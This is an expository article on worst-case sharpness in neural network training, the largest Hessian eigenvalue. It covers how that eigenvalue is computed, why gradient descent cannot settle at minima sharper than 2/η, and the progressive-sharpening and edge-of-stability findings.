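# Worst-case sharpness: the largest Hessian eigenvalue and how large learning rates limit it

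## What worst-case sharpness measures

Worst-case sharpness measures how strongly a model's training loss curves around the current parameters, in the direction where it curves most. It is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Researchers track it partly because it limits the learning rate, since gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, cannot settle where the curvature is too large for its step size. They also track it because of an idea, dating back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, that models perform better on new data when training ends in a flat part of the loss. That idea is still disputed.

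### Loss, gradient and learning rate

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Collect these into a vector θ with p entries. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the network's output lies from the correct one. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of the p partial derivatives of L. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short enough step the other way lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent repeats the update

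θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where the learning rate η, also known as the step size, is a positive number that scales each step. "Full-batch" means that every gradient averages over the whole training set, and the plain name "gradient descent" refers to this version. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes the same update with a gradient estimated from a random batch of examples. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the usual batch size. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, the iterates of gradient descent approach a continuous curve that solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This curve is the gradient flow, and it shows where training would go if the size of the steps had no effect of its own.

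A low training loss does not guarantee good generalisation, which is how well a trained model does on data outside its training set. Keskar and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, once with small batches and once with large ones. Both versions reached 99.99% accuracy on the training images, but on unseen images the small-batch version scored 89.2% and the large-batch version 87.3%. Because the two solutions had the same training accuracy, the researchers looked at the shape of the loss around each.

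### The Hessian and its largest eigenvalue

For a function of one variable, the second derivative gives the curvature. A loss L with p parameters has a second derivative for every pair of them, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and these form a p × p matrix, the Hessian H(θ). When the second derivatives are continuous, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so H is symmetric. The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv, the ordinary second derivative of L along a straight line in that direction.

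An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches or flips without turning: Hv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric p × p matrix has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_p of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_p. Any direction v of length 1 is a combination Σ cᵢuᵢ with Σ cᵢ² = 1, and multiplying out gives

vᵀHv = Σᵢ cᵢ²λᵢ

So the curvature in any direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when v = u₁. The sharpness at θ is this maximum:

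S(θ) = λ_max(H(θ)) = max vᵀH(θ)v over all v of length 1

The second derivative of the loss is largest along the top eigenvector u. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use "sharpness" only for this largest eigenvalue, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, use the same definition and symbol. Networks with ReLU units have no second derivative at some parameter values because ReLU has a kink at zero. For such cases, *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) uses a one-sided second derivative along each direction v and takes the largest value.

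Many papers write the sharpness as ‖H‖₂, the operator norm or spectral norm. This norm is the largest factor by which H can lengthen a vector, and for a symmetric matrix it equals the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It equals λ_max exactly when no negative eigenvalue is larger in size than λ_max. For example, ½x² − (3/2)y² has Hessian eigenvalues 1 and −3, so its sharpness is 1 and its operator norm is 3. The two always agree at a minimum, because a negative eigenvalue would mean the loss falls in some direction. They can differ during training, though this is usually harmless. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points to the widespread view that deep networks stop at stationary points that are not true minima, which leaves some eigenvalues negative.

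### Where the "worst case" comes in

Suppose θ* is a minimum and someone shifts the parameters by a small vector δ of length ρ. The gradient at θ* is zero, so the Taylor expansion starts with the second-order term. Writing δ = ρv with v of length 1,

L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ = (ρ²/2) · vᵀHv

and the largest value of the right-hand side over all directions v is

(ρ²/2) · S(θ*)

With a sharpness of 200, a shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by at most about 1, as far as the quadratic approximation holds. The largest increase comes from a shift along the top eigenvector, in either direction.

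Away from a minimum, the gradient also affects the worst-case loss. Under the quadratic approximation, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, bound the worst loss within distance ρ by L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖ + (ρ²/2)·S(θ). This is an upper bound because steepest ascent and greatest curvature may lie in different directions, in which case no single shift can produce the full increase from both.

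The loss may curve much more sharply in the worst direction than in a typical one. When Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around their large-batch solutions, it rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions. The average curvature over random directions depends instead on the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues.

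### What the Hessian contains under squared loss

For squared loss the Hessian splits into two parts that behave very differently. Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output on example i, a single number, let yᵢ be its target, and let rᵢ = fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ be the residual, the error on that example. The loss is L = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ², and its gradient is (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇fᵢ. Differentiating once more with the product rule gives

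H = (1/n) JᵀJ + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

where J, the Jacobian, is the n × p matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. The first term is the Gauss-Newton part and the second is the residual part. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) uses this split to bound the sharpness by the sum of the two parts' operator norms.

If the model fits every training example exactly, all the rᵢ are zero and only the Gauss-Newton part remains. The sharpness is then the largest value of vᵀ(JᵀJ/n)v = ‖Jv‖²/n over unit vectors v, where ‖Jv‖²/n is the mean squared rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along v. If such a solution is sharp, some small change in the parameters changes the outputs a lot. Because JᵀJ has rank at most n, a network with p > n parameters has at least p − n directions of zero curvature at such a solution.

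When the error is not zero, the residual part can shift the largest eigenvalue by at most its operator norm. In practice the shift tends to be small. For general losses, Cohen and colleagues weight each example's contribution to the first term by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. They report that this first term usually dominates. In a run on two CIFAR-10 classes, its largest eigenvalue closely followed the full Hessian's.

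### An example with two parameters

The smallest model that shows all this multiplies its input by a and then by b. Train it on one example with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Its Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a hyperbola with two branches. Each branch is a manifold of minimisers, a connected smooth set of parameters that all reach the minimum loss. On it the off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. The other must then equal the sum of the diagonal entries:

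S(a, b) = a² + b² wherever ab = 1

The Gauss-Newton part gives the same answer because the output ab has gradient (b, a), whose squared length is a² + b². Gan (2026) proves more generally in *Product-Stability* that for any loss l(ab), the sharpness at a minimum is l″·(a² + b²). The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is tangent to the hyperbola, and the top eigenvector is perpendicular to it.

Every point with ab = 1 computes the same function, multiplication by 1, yet the sharpness varies without limit.

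| Minimum (a, b) | Function computed | Sharpness a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x ↦ x | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | x ↦ x | 4.25 |
| (10, 0.1) | x ↦ x | 100.01 |

The lowest sharpness at any minimum is 2, which occurs only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). By the worst-case formula, a shift of length 0.1 from (1, 1) along the top eigenvector should raise the loss by (0.01/2) × 2 = 0.01. The exact increase is 0.0107 when both parameters grow and 0.0093 when both shrink. The difference comes mostly from the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, which the formula drops. This term accounts for how curvature changes from place to place.

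In real networks too, multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number α and dividing the outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that, for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, such rescaling can push the Hessian's operator norm at a minimum above any chosen value, provided the Hessian there is not zero. Sharpness is therefore a property of the parameters, and two models that compute the same function can have very different sharpness.

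### How researchers compute it

For two parameters the Hessian fits on a napkin. A ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million parameters, has a Hessian with some 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill about two million gigabytes in single precision. Finding the top eigenvalue does not require any of them individually, only the product of H with a given vector v. Since v is constant, that product is itself a gradient:

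Hv = ∇(∇L(θ) · v)

According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), a Hessian-vector product takes two passes of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. On 128 images with a ResNet-50, one product took about five seconds on an Apple laptop-class processor.

Power iteration uses these products to estimate the largest eigenvalue. As described in *PyHessian* (2019), which presents a software tool for such measurements, it starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along uᵢ by λᵢ, so the component with the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the rest, and vᵀHv, where v is the current vector, converges to that eigenvalue. The speed of convergence depends on the ratio λ₂/λ₁ and on the starting vector. In a space of a billion dimensions, a random unit vector's component along the top eigenvector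 is typically around 1/30,000, so if the ratio is 0.9, about a hundred rounds can pass before that component outweighs the others.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which is the operator norm up to sign. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that on rare occasions this eigenvalue is negative. If power iteration returns a negative value −c, a second run on H + cI, whose eigenvalues are all at least zero, converges to S + c.

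The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span all the intermediate vectors v, Hv, H²v and so on, then finds the largest eigenvalue of H restricted to that small subspace. Even so, the computation over a full dataset was once very slow. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) reports about 20 hours for 90 Lanczos iterations on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet, a large image collection. Many published values therefore come from a sample of the data. For their standard networks on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues computed the sharpness on the first 5,000 of the 50,000 training images.

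Tracking the sharpness throughout training takes less compute than measuring it from scratch at every step, because the top eigenvector moves slowly. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) start each power iteration from the top eigenvector found at the previous training step. They prove that the angle between successive top eigenvectors is small when the step is short, the Hessian changes gradually and a clear gap separates λ₁ from λ₂. With this warm start, fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step sufficed for transformers with billions of parameters.

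S is also hard to measure in large language models, because some of the fast attention code they run on has no second derivatives implemented. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, use a proxy that needs only evaluations of the loss. The proxy is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. Finding η_c usually takes five or six evaluations, and they applied the method to models of up to 7 billion parameters. For gradient descent on a locally quadratic loss, the proxy equals the curvature along the gradient, so it can be smaller than S and matches S only when the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector.

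### Other things called sharpness

Sharpness has several definitions in the literature. Keskar and colleagues define it as the largest loss increase within a small box around the solution, divided by 1 + L and expressed as a percentage. Dinh and colleagues show that if the box is replaced by a ball of radius ε, this measure is approximately ‖H‖₂ε²/(2(1 + L)) at a minimum, which is the worst-case formula above with a normalising factor. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) uses "worst-case sharpness" for the loss increase itself, though elsewhere the term means the eigenvalue. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, distinguish three kinds of loss increase, from shifts along the worst direction, the gradient or a random direction. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*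 (2026) rescales the Hessian by the size of the parameters before taking its top eigenvalue, to reduce the ambiguity shown by the two-parameter example. For studying how training proceeds, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) describes the plain top eigenvalue as the most relevant of the available definitions.

Optimisation theory has its own name for a closely related idea. A function is β-smooth if its gradient never changes faster than β times the distance moved:

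‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′

For a twice-differentiable loss, this is the same as requiring ‖H(θ)‖₂ ≤ β at every θ, so it caps the sharpness everywhere. Textbooks usually write the constant as L and call the property L-smoothness. Confusingly, a larger smoothness constant permits a sharper function. Many convergence proofs for gradient descent assume such a bound, either globally or, as Cohen and colleagues point out, at least along the path that training takes. The loss ½(ab − 1)² has no global bound, because its sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², which grows without limit along the set of minima.

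## Why gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η

If a loss has the same curvature everywhere, one line of algebra gives the largest learning rate at which gradient descent converges. The curvature of a neural network loss varies, but it is nearly constant very close to a minimum. This is enough to prove that gradient descent with learning rate η almost never converges to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

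### Quadratic losses

Take a loss with one parameter, f(x) = ½ax² with a > 0. Its minimum is at zero, its slope at x is ax and its second derivative is a everywhere. A gradient descent step gives

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηax_t = (1 − ηa)x_t

so after t steps the error is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times what it was at the start. Adding a linear term to f moves the minimum, but the distance from the new minimum obeys the same rule.

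If ηa is below 1, the factor 1 − ηa is positive and x moves towards zero from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it on the other side. At ηa = 2 the factor is −1, and x jumps back and forth between two points forever. If ηa is above 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, so the error grows exponentially and alternates in sign. The stability threshold is therefore a = 2/η.

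With many parameters and a loss ½θᵀAθ, the Hessian is the matrix A at every point and the update is θ ← (I − ηA)θ. The component cᵢ of θ along the eigenvector uᵢ updates as cᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢ, so each component follows the one-dimensional rule with its own eigenvalue λᵢ, independently of the others. A single eigenvalue above 2/η makes gradient descent diverge, unless the component along that eigenvector is exactly zero at the start. A negative eigenvalue gives a factor above 1 at any learning rate, so the component along its eigenvector grows without changing sign.

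Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The table extends their example with the size of each component after 50 steps, if both start at 1.

| Learning rate | Threshold 2/η | Factor, eigenvalue 20 | Factor, eigenvalue 1 | Sharp component after 50 steps | Flat component after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
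| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 9,100 | 0.003 |

The larger learning rate speeds up convergence in the flat direction but causes divergence in the sharp one. The loss can still fall at first. Suppose η = 0.11 and the starting point has a component of 0.01 in the sharp direction and 10 in the flat direction. The loss falls from 50 to about 1.4 over 17 steps, because progress in the flat direction outweighs the growing oscillation in the sharp one, and then rises without limit.

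### The descent lemma

For losses that are not quadratic, the textbook tool is the descent lemma. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state it in terms of sharpness. Assume that S(θ) ≤ ℓ at every θ. Then one step of gradient descent satisfies

L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − (η(2 − ηℓ)/2) · ‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

The proof is a Taylor expansion of the loss along the step −η∇L. The first-order term lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖². The second-order term can raise it by at most ½ℓη²‖∇L‖², because the curvature is at most ℓ in every direction. Adding the two terms gives the formula, a loss change of at most −η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L‖².

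When η < 2/ℓ, the bracket is positive, so every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/ℓ, which is why 1/ℓ is a popular learning rate. If the loss cannot go below zero, it can only decrease by a finite amount, so the gradients must shrink towards zero in the long run.

When the learning rate is above 2/ℓ, the lemma no longer guarantees that the loss falls, but the loss need not rise. The lemma also makes a strong assumption, that the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, and even the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)² has no finite ℓ. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, argue that for models used in practice one has to drop both the global bound and the limit on the learning rate. However, the proof only needs the sharpness to stay below 2/η on the straight line between one iterate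 and the next.

### Minima that repel

The descent lemma gives a condition for making progress. To find out where gradient descent can end up, look at a minimum θ* and at iterates very close to it. The gradient there is approximately H(θ_t − θ*), with H the Hessian at θ*, so

θ_{t+1} − θ* ≈ (I − ηH)(θ_t − θ*)

As in the quadratic case, the eigenvalues of H at a minimum are never negative, so the factors 1 − ηλᵢ never exceed 1. A component therefore grows only if its factor is below −1, which happens exactly when λᵢ > 2/η. Directions along a manifold of minimisers have eigenvalue zero and factor 1, so to this approximation a displacement along them neither grows nor shrinks.

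*How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) turned this into a criterion for which minima a training algorithm can reach. It calls a minimum linearly stable if, under the linearised update, the distance from it never exceeds some constant multiple of the initial distance. For full-batch gradient descent, the criterion is S(θ*) ≤ 2/η. The criterion for SGD is stricter, and according to *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the trace of the Hessian must be at most 2/η. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* (Nar and Sastry, 2018) also argued that the learning rate determines which local optima gradient descent can converge to.

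Wu and colleagues tested the repulsion directly. They trained a network by gradient descent at η = 0.1 on 1,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and reached a minimum with sharpness 19.7, just under the threshold of 20. They then restarted gradient descent from there at η = 0.3 and η = 0.5, where the thresholds are 6.7 and 4. Both runs left the minimum, as the criterion predicts.

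In the two-parameter example, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². At η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, so (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are stable, but (10, 0.1), with sharpness about 100, is not. At η = 0.5, (2, 0.5) is also unstable, because its factor is 1 − 0.5 × 4.25 = −1.125, which is larger than 1 in magnitude. Every minimum has sharpness at least 2, so all of them are unstable once η exceeds 1. In Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's experiments, the iterates converged to points in the stable part of the hyperbola at η = 0.4 and did not converge at η = 1.1.

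### The theorem and its conditions

Gradient descent can still converge to an unstable minimum from certain starting points. In the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a run at η = 0.11 converges if it starts with no component along the sharp direction. These starting points form a line in the plane, which has measure zero (no area), so a randomly drawn starting point lands on it with probability zero. The theorem extends this observation to general losses.

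Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) proved in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that, under three conditions, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a stationary point (a point with zero gradient) sharper than 2/η form a set of measure zero. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable. The Hessian must not have 1/η as an eigenvalue at any stationary point. The update map G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ) must be regular, or non-singular, meaning that the points it sends into any set of measure zero themselves form a set of measure zero.

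The proof uses the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. Each unstable stationary point has a small ball around it that contains a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space. Iterates can stay in the ball forever only if they lie on this surface. A run that converges to the point eventually stays in the ball, so it lies on the surface from some step t onwards. Its starting point is therefore in the set that t applications of G map into the surface. The surface has measure zero, and by regularity so does that set. Countably many balls cover all the unstable stationary points, so the union of these sets over all balls and all t also has measure zero.

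The conclusion is false without the regularity assumption. For example, a one-parameter loss can have slope 10θ for |θ| < 0.1 and 2θ for |θ| > 1, with a smooth join in between. Its minimum at zero has sharpness 10. At η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, yet every starting point with |θ| > 1 reaches the minimum in one step, since θ − 0.5 × 2θ = 0, and stays there. At η = 0.49, a run from θ = 3 instead lands at 0.06 and then at −0.234, already moving away from the minimum. The counterexample works only because the curvature is exactly 1/η over a whole region.

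For neural networks, this can happen only at exceptional learning rates. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, proved that the map is non-singular at almost every learning rate for networks built from fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention layers, including those with ReLU units. Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025), in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium*, removed the remaining side conditions for twice continuously differentiable losses that are "definable", a class that contains polynomials, exponentials, logarithms, softmax and their compositions. They proved that for almost every learning rate and starting point, if gradient descent converges, then every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the limit lies between 0 and 2/η. This result does not cover ReLU networks, because their loss has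 kinks.

### Thresholds with momentum

Momentum methods keep a velocity v, which carries part of each step over into the next. With a momentum coefficient β between 0 and 1, Polyak momentum, also called the heavy-ball method, updates

v ← βv − η∇L(θ), then θ ← θ + v

Nesterov momentum differs only in that it takes the gradient at θ + βv, the point the parameters would reach from the velocity alone.

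The thresholds are the curvatures a at which the iterate can oscillate steadily on a one-dimensional quadratic, with x going to −x at every step. When the iterate is at x, the last step was v = 2x and the next must be −2x. For Polyak momentum this requires 2βx − ηax = −2x, or ηa = 2 + 2β. For Nesterov momentum the gradient is taken at x + 2βx, where it is 1 + 2β times as large, so the condition is ηa(1 + 2β) = 2 + 2β. Cohen and colleagues proved that on a quadratic both methods diverge once the sharpness exceeds these values.

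| Method | Threshold | At η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | about 136 |

Polyak momentum remains stable at higher curvature because during an oscillation the velocity points away from the minimum and cancels part of the oversized gradient step. The advantage is larger than the table suggests, because under a steady gradient, momentum with β = 0.9 and η = 0.01 builds up to steps ten times as long. It then moves as fast as plain gradient descent at η = 0.1, for which the threshold is only 20.

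Bolte and colleagues extended both momentum thresholds from quadratics to the same general losses as before. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with mini-batches and a fixed learning rate. The largest Hessian eigenvalues at the end of training were smaller with β = 0.9 than without momentum, although the Polyak threshold is higher than 2/η. This is consistent with the theory because the threshold is only an upper bound. They tentatively suggest that the eigenvalues were smaller because momentum also averages out the noise of mini-batch gradients, which the deterministic theory leaves out.

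### What the threshold leaves open

These results limit the sharpness only at the point where a run settles, if it does, and not along the way. They are also of little help in understanding training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Wu and colleagues avoided it in their experiments because its Hessian vanishes at the minima, so a quadratic approximation there has no curvature and cannot determine whether a minimum is stable.

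The threshold also does not determine which of the permitted minima a run will reach. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) shows this for a factorisation problem in which, as in the two-parameter example, sharpness at a minimum equals the squared length of the parameter vector. For any point on the boundary of the region from which gradient descent converges, and any range of sharpness between the lowest possible value and 2/η, there is a set of starting points arbitrarily close to that point, with positive measure, that all lead to minima in that range. The stability argument also does not explain why sharpness usually climbs to the threshold and stays near it in neural network training. Bolte and colleagues describe a proof of that part of the phenomenon as open.

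Gradient descent often doesn't diverge even when the minimum is sharper than 2/η. Linear instability describes only the neighbourhood of the minimum, and the loss may curve less farther out. Consider L(x) = 3 ln cosh x at η = 1. Its curvature at zero is 3, above the threshold of 2, so a run from x = 0.01 at first roughly doubles its distance from the minimum at every step, as it would on a quadratic. But the magnitude of the slope, 3 tanh x, never exceeds 3, and the growth stops once x is jumping between about 1.29 and −1.29. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, give a local condition under which gradient descent settles into such a two-step orbit. The condition involves derivatives of the loss beyond the second, which a quadratic model leaves out.

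Gradient descent can also find a flatter minimum instead of settling into an orbit. Damian and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues gave no mechanism for this. Ahn and colleagues compare two small models that each learn to map the input 1 to 0. One computes θ₁θ₂ and the other θ₁tanh(θ₂), both with squared error. Both start at (13, 0.01) with η = 2/150, so the threshold 2/η is 150. The nearest minimum, (13, 0), has sharpness 338. The first model quickly diverges, while the second travels along the valley of minima until it converges to one with sharpness of about 150. The two models have the same Hessian at every minimum with θ₂ = 0, so the difference must come from higher derivatives of the loss.

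## What happens to sharpness when neural networks are trained

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout training and found that in most networks it climbs to 2/η and then stays close to that value. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has none of the randomness of mini-batches, so the pattern is easier to see.

### The climb

Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units each, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss is the squared error against a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At η = 2/600, the stability threshold is 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, but it was still below 600 when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly and they stopped the run.

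While the sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, it usually keeps rising, a tendency Cohen and colleagues named progressive sharpening. They plotted the sharpness against training time, the number of steps multiplied by η, and the curves for different learning rates overlapped until each reached its own threshold. Up to that point, all the runs follow the gradient flow at different speeds. A run at η = 0.02 leaves that path when the sharpness reaches 100, and a run at η = 0.01 follows it until the sharpness reaches 200.

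### At the threshold

They trained the same network at η = 0.01, paused when the sharpness reached 200 and recorded the top eigenvector. They then resumed training and tracked the parameters' component along that eigenvector. The component oscillated with growing amplitude, as it would on a quadratic loss. At first the oscillation was too small to stop the loss from falling at every step, but around 215 steps after the sharpness reached 200, the loss spiked.

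Unlike on a quadratic, the loss then came back down, and it fell overall across 1,000 steps, though not at every step. The sharpness stopped climbing and hovered at 200 or just above it. This phase is called the edge of stability. The excess over 2/η was tiny with squared loss and small but visible with cross-entropy. The next few Hessian eigenvalues also rose, then levelled off near 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how well a quadratic model describes each phase. At several points in a run with η = 2/200, they replaced the real loss with its second-order Taylor expansion around the current parameters and continued training on that. When they switched at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, before the edge of stability, the two loss curves almost overlapped. When they switched at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the run on the expansion quickly diverged while the real one kept making progress.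 The terms that the expansion drops must therefore be what prevents divergence.

Cutting the learning rate partway through training shows that the learning rate limits the sharpness, which does not level off merely because the network has no sharper regions left to reach. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness hovered at 200, and at step 6,000 they lowered η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. In runs at η = 0.01 with either Polyak or Nesterov momentum, the sharpness also rose to the threshold that the quadratic analysis predicts for each method and momentum coefficient, and levelled off there.

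### How far sharpness would rise without the limit

Gradient flow shows how sharp a network would become if the learning rate imposed no limit. Cohen and colleagues approximated it with a Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations numerically. When they used this method to train a VGG network, a deep convolutional image classifier, on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2227.6.

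Sharpness peaks at 2227.6 under gradient flow on this network, so gradient descent would need a learning rate under 2/2227.6, or about 0.0009, to keep sharpness below 2/η throughout training. At that rate, training to 99% accuracy would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network reached 99% accuracy in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer. The small tanh network, trained with cross-entropy, took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that avoided the edge of stability and 1,000 at a larger one.

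Cohen and colleagues trained eleven network designs on the 5,000 images, including the tanh network, and found the same pattern in all of them. They also found it in a Transformer language model, a linear network (one without any nonlinearity) and three standard image classifiers. The Transformer and the linear network did not follow the gradient flow closely even below the threshold, but their sharpness still rose to about 2/η. Mini-batch training follows this pattern less consistently, and with small batches the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value.

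### Earlier observations

Cohen and colleagues credit earlier work with parts of this picture. In 2018, Xing and colleagues observed that full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss unevenly while the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley. The same year, Wu and colleagues reported minima whose sharpness was approximately 2/η, rather than well below it. Progressive sharpening explains why the sharpness was so close to this limit.

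In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues reported that during SGD training the sharpness rises early to a peak, which is lower for large learning rates and small batches. In 2020 they conjectured that SGD increases the sharpness as long as the algorithm is stable. For full batches their stability criterion reduces to 2/η, so Cohen and colleagues credit them with conjecturing the edge of stability. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran no full-batch experiments, so they did not observe it.

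### Where the pattern weakens

With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training. If there are two classes and the network gives the correct one probability p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p). This factor scales each example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, and it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can lower the loss by scaling up the last layer, which pushes p towards 1 on those examples and the factor towards zero.

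Cohen and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars and found that the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/n kept rising while the sharpness fell. J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, so the outputs were still becoming more sensitive to the parameters. The sharpness fell because of the loss function's second derivatives with respect to the outputs, which JᵀJ/n leaves out.

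The size of the rise also depends on the network and the task:

- **Depth and data.** The sharpness rose more in deeper networks and with more training images. For shallow networks or easy tasks the rise can be so small that a learning rate below the threshold throughout is quite practical.
- **Width.** In runs with cross-entropy and hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, wider networks sharpened less. Theory predicts no sharpening at all in the limit of infinite width, under a particular scaling of the weights. However, experiments in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* suggest that the trend may not hold for squared loss.
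- **Batch normalisation.** This common technique rescales the activations inside a network. When Cohen and colleagues combined it with squared loss in a convolutional network, the sharpness plunged at the start and never returned to its initial value.
- **Kinked activations.** In some ReLU networks, the sharpness levelled off a little below 2/η.

Lee and Lee trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ten momentum-type optimisers, in batches of 4,096 images, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. Because momentum lengthens the steps, they compared runs by the learning rate multiplied by the factor by which momentum lengthens steps under a steady gradient. On that scale, the final sharpness was almost the same for all ten optimisers until each reached its own stability limit. At the lowest learning rates, where the loss hardly fell in 200,000 steps, the sharpness ended below its starting value. It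 ended above that value only for a middle range of rates. The rise in sharpness therefore depends on the model and the data, while the optimiser sets the level at which it stops.

### The condition for sharpening

None of this explains why the sharpness rises in the first place, and Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know. Under gradient flow the parameters move along −∇L, so by the chain rule

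dS/dt = −∇L(θ) · ∇S(θ)

wherever the top eigenvalue is distinct from the others, so that ∇S exists. As *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) puts it, sharpening happens when this product is positive. An explanation has to show why the direction that lowers the loss also tends to raise the curvature. Several analyses of the edge of stability take this for granted. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* makes this point about the self-stabilisation theory of Damian and colleagues, and *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) makes it about an earlier four-stage analysis.

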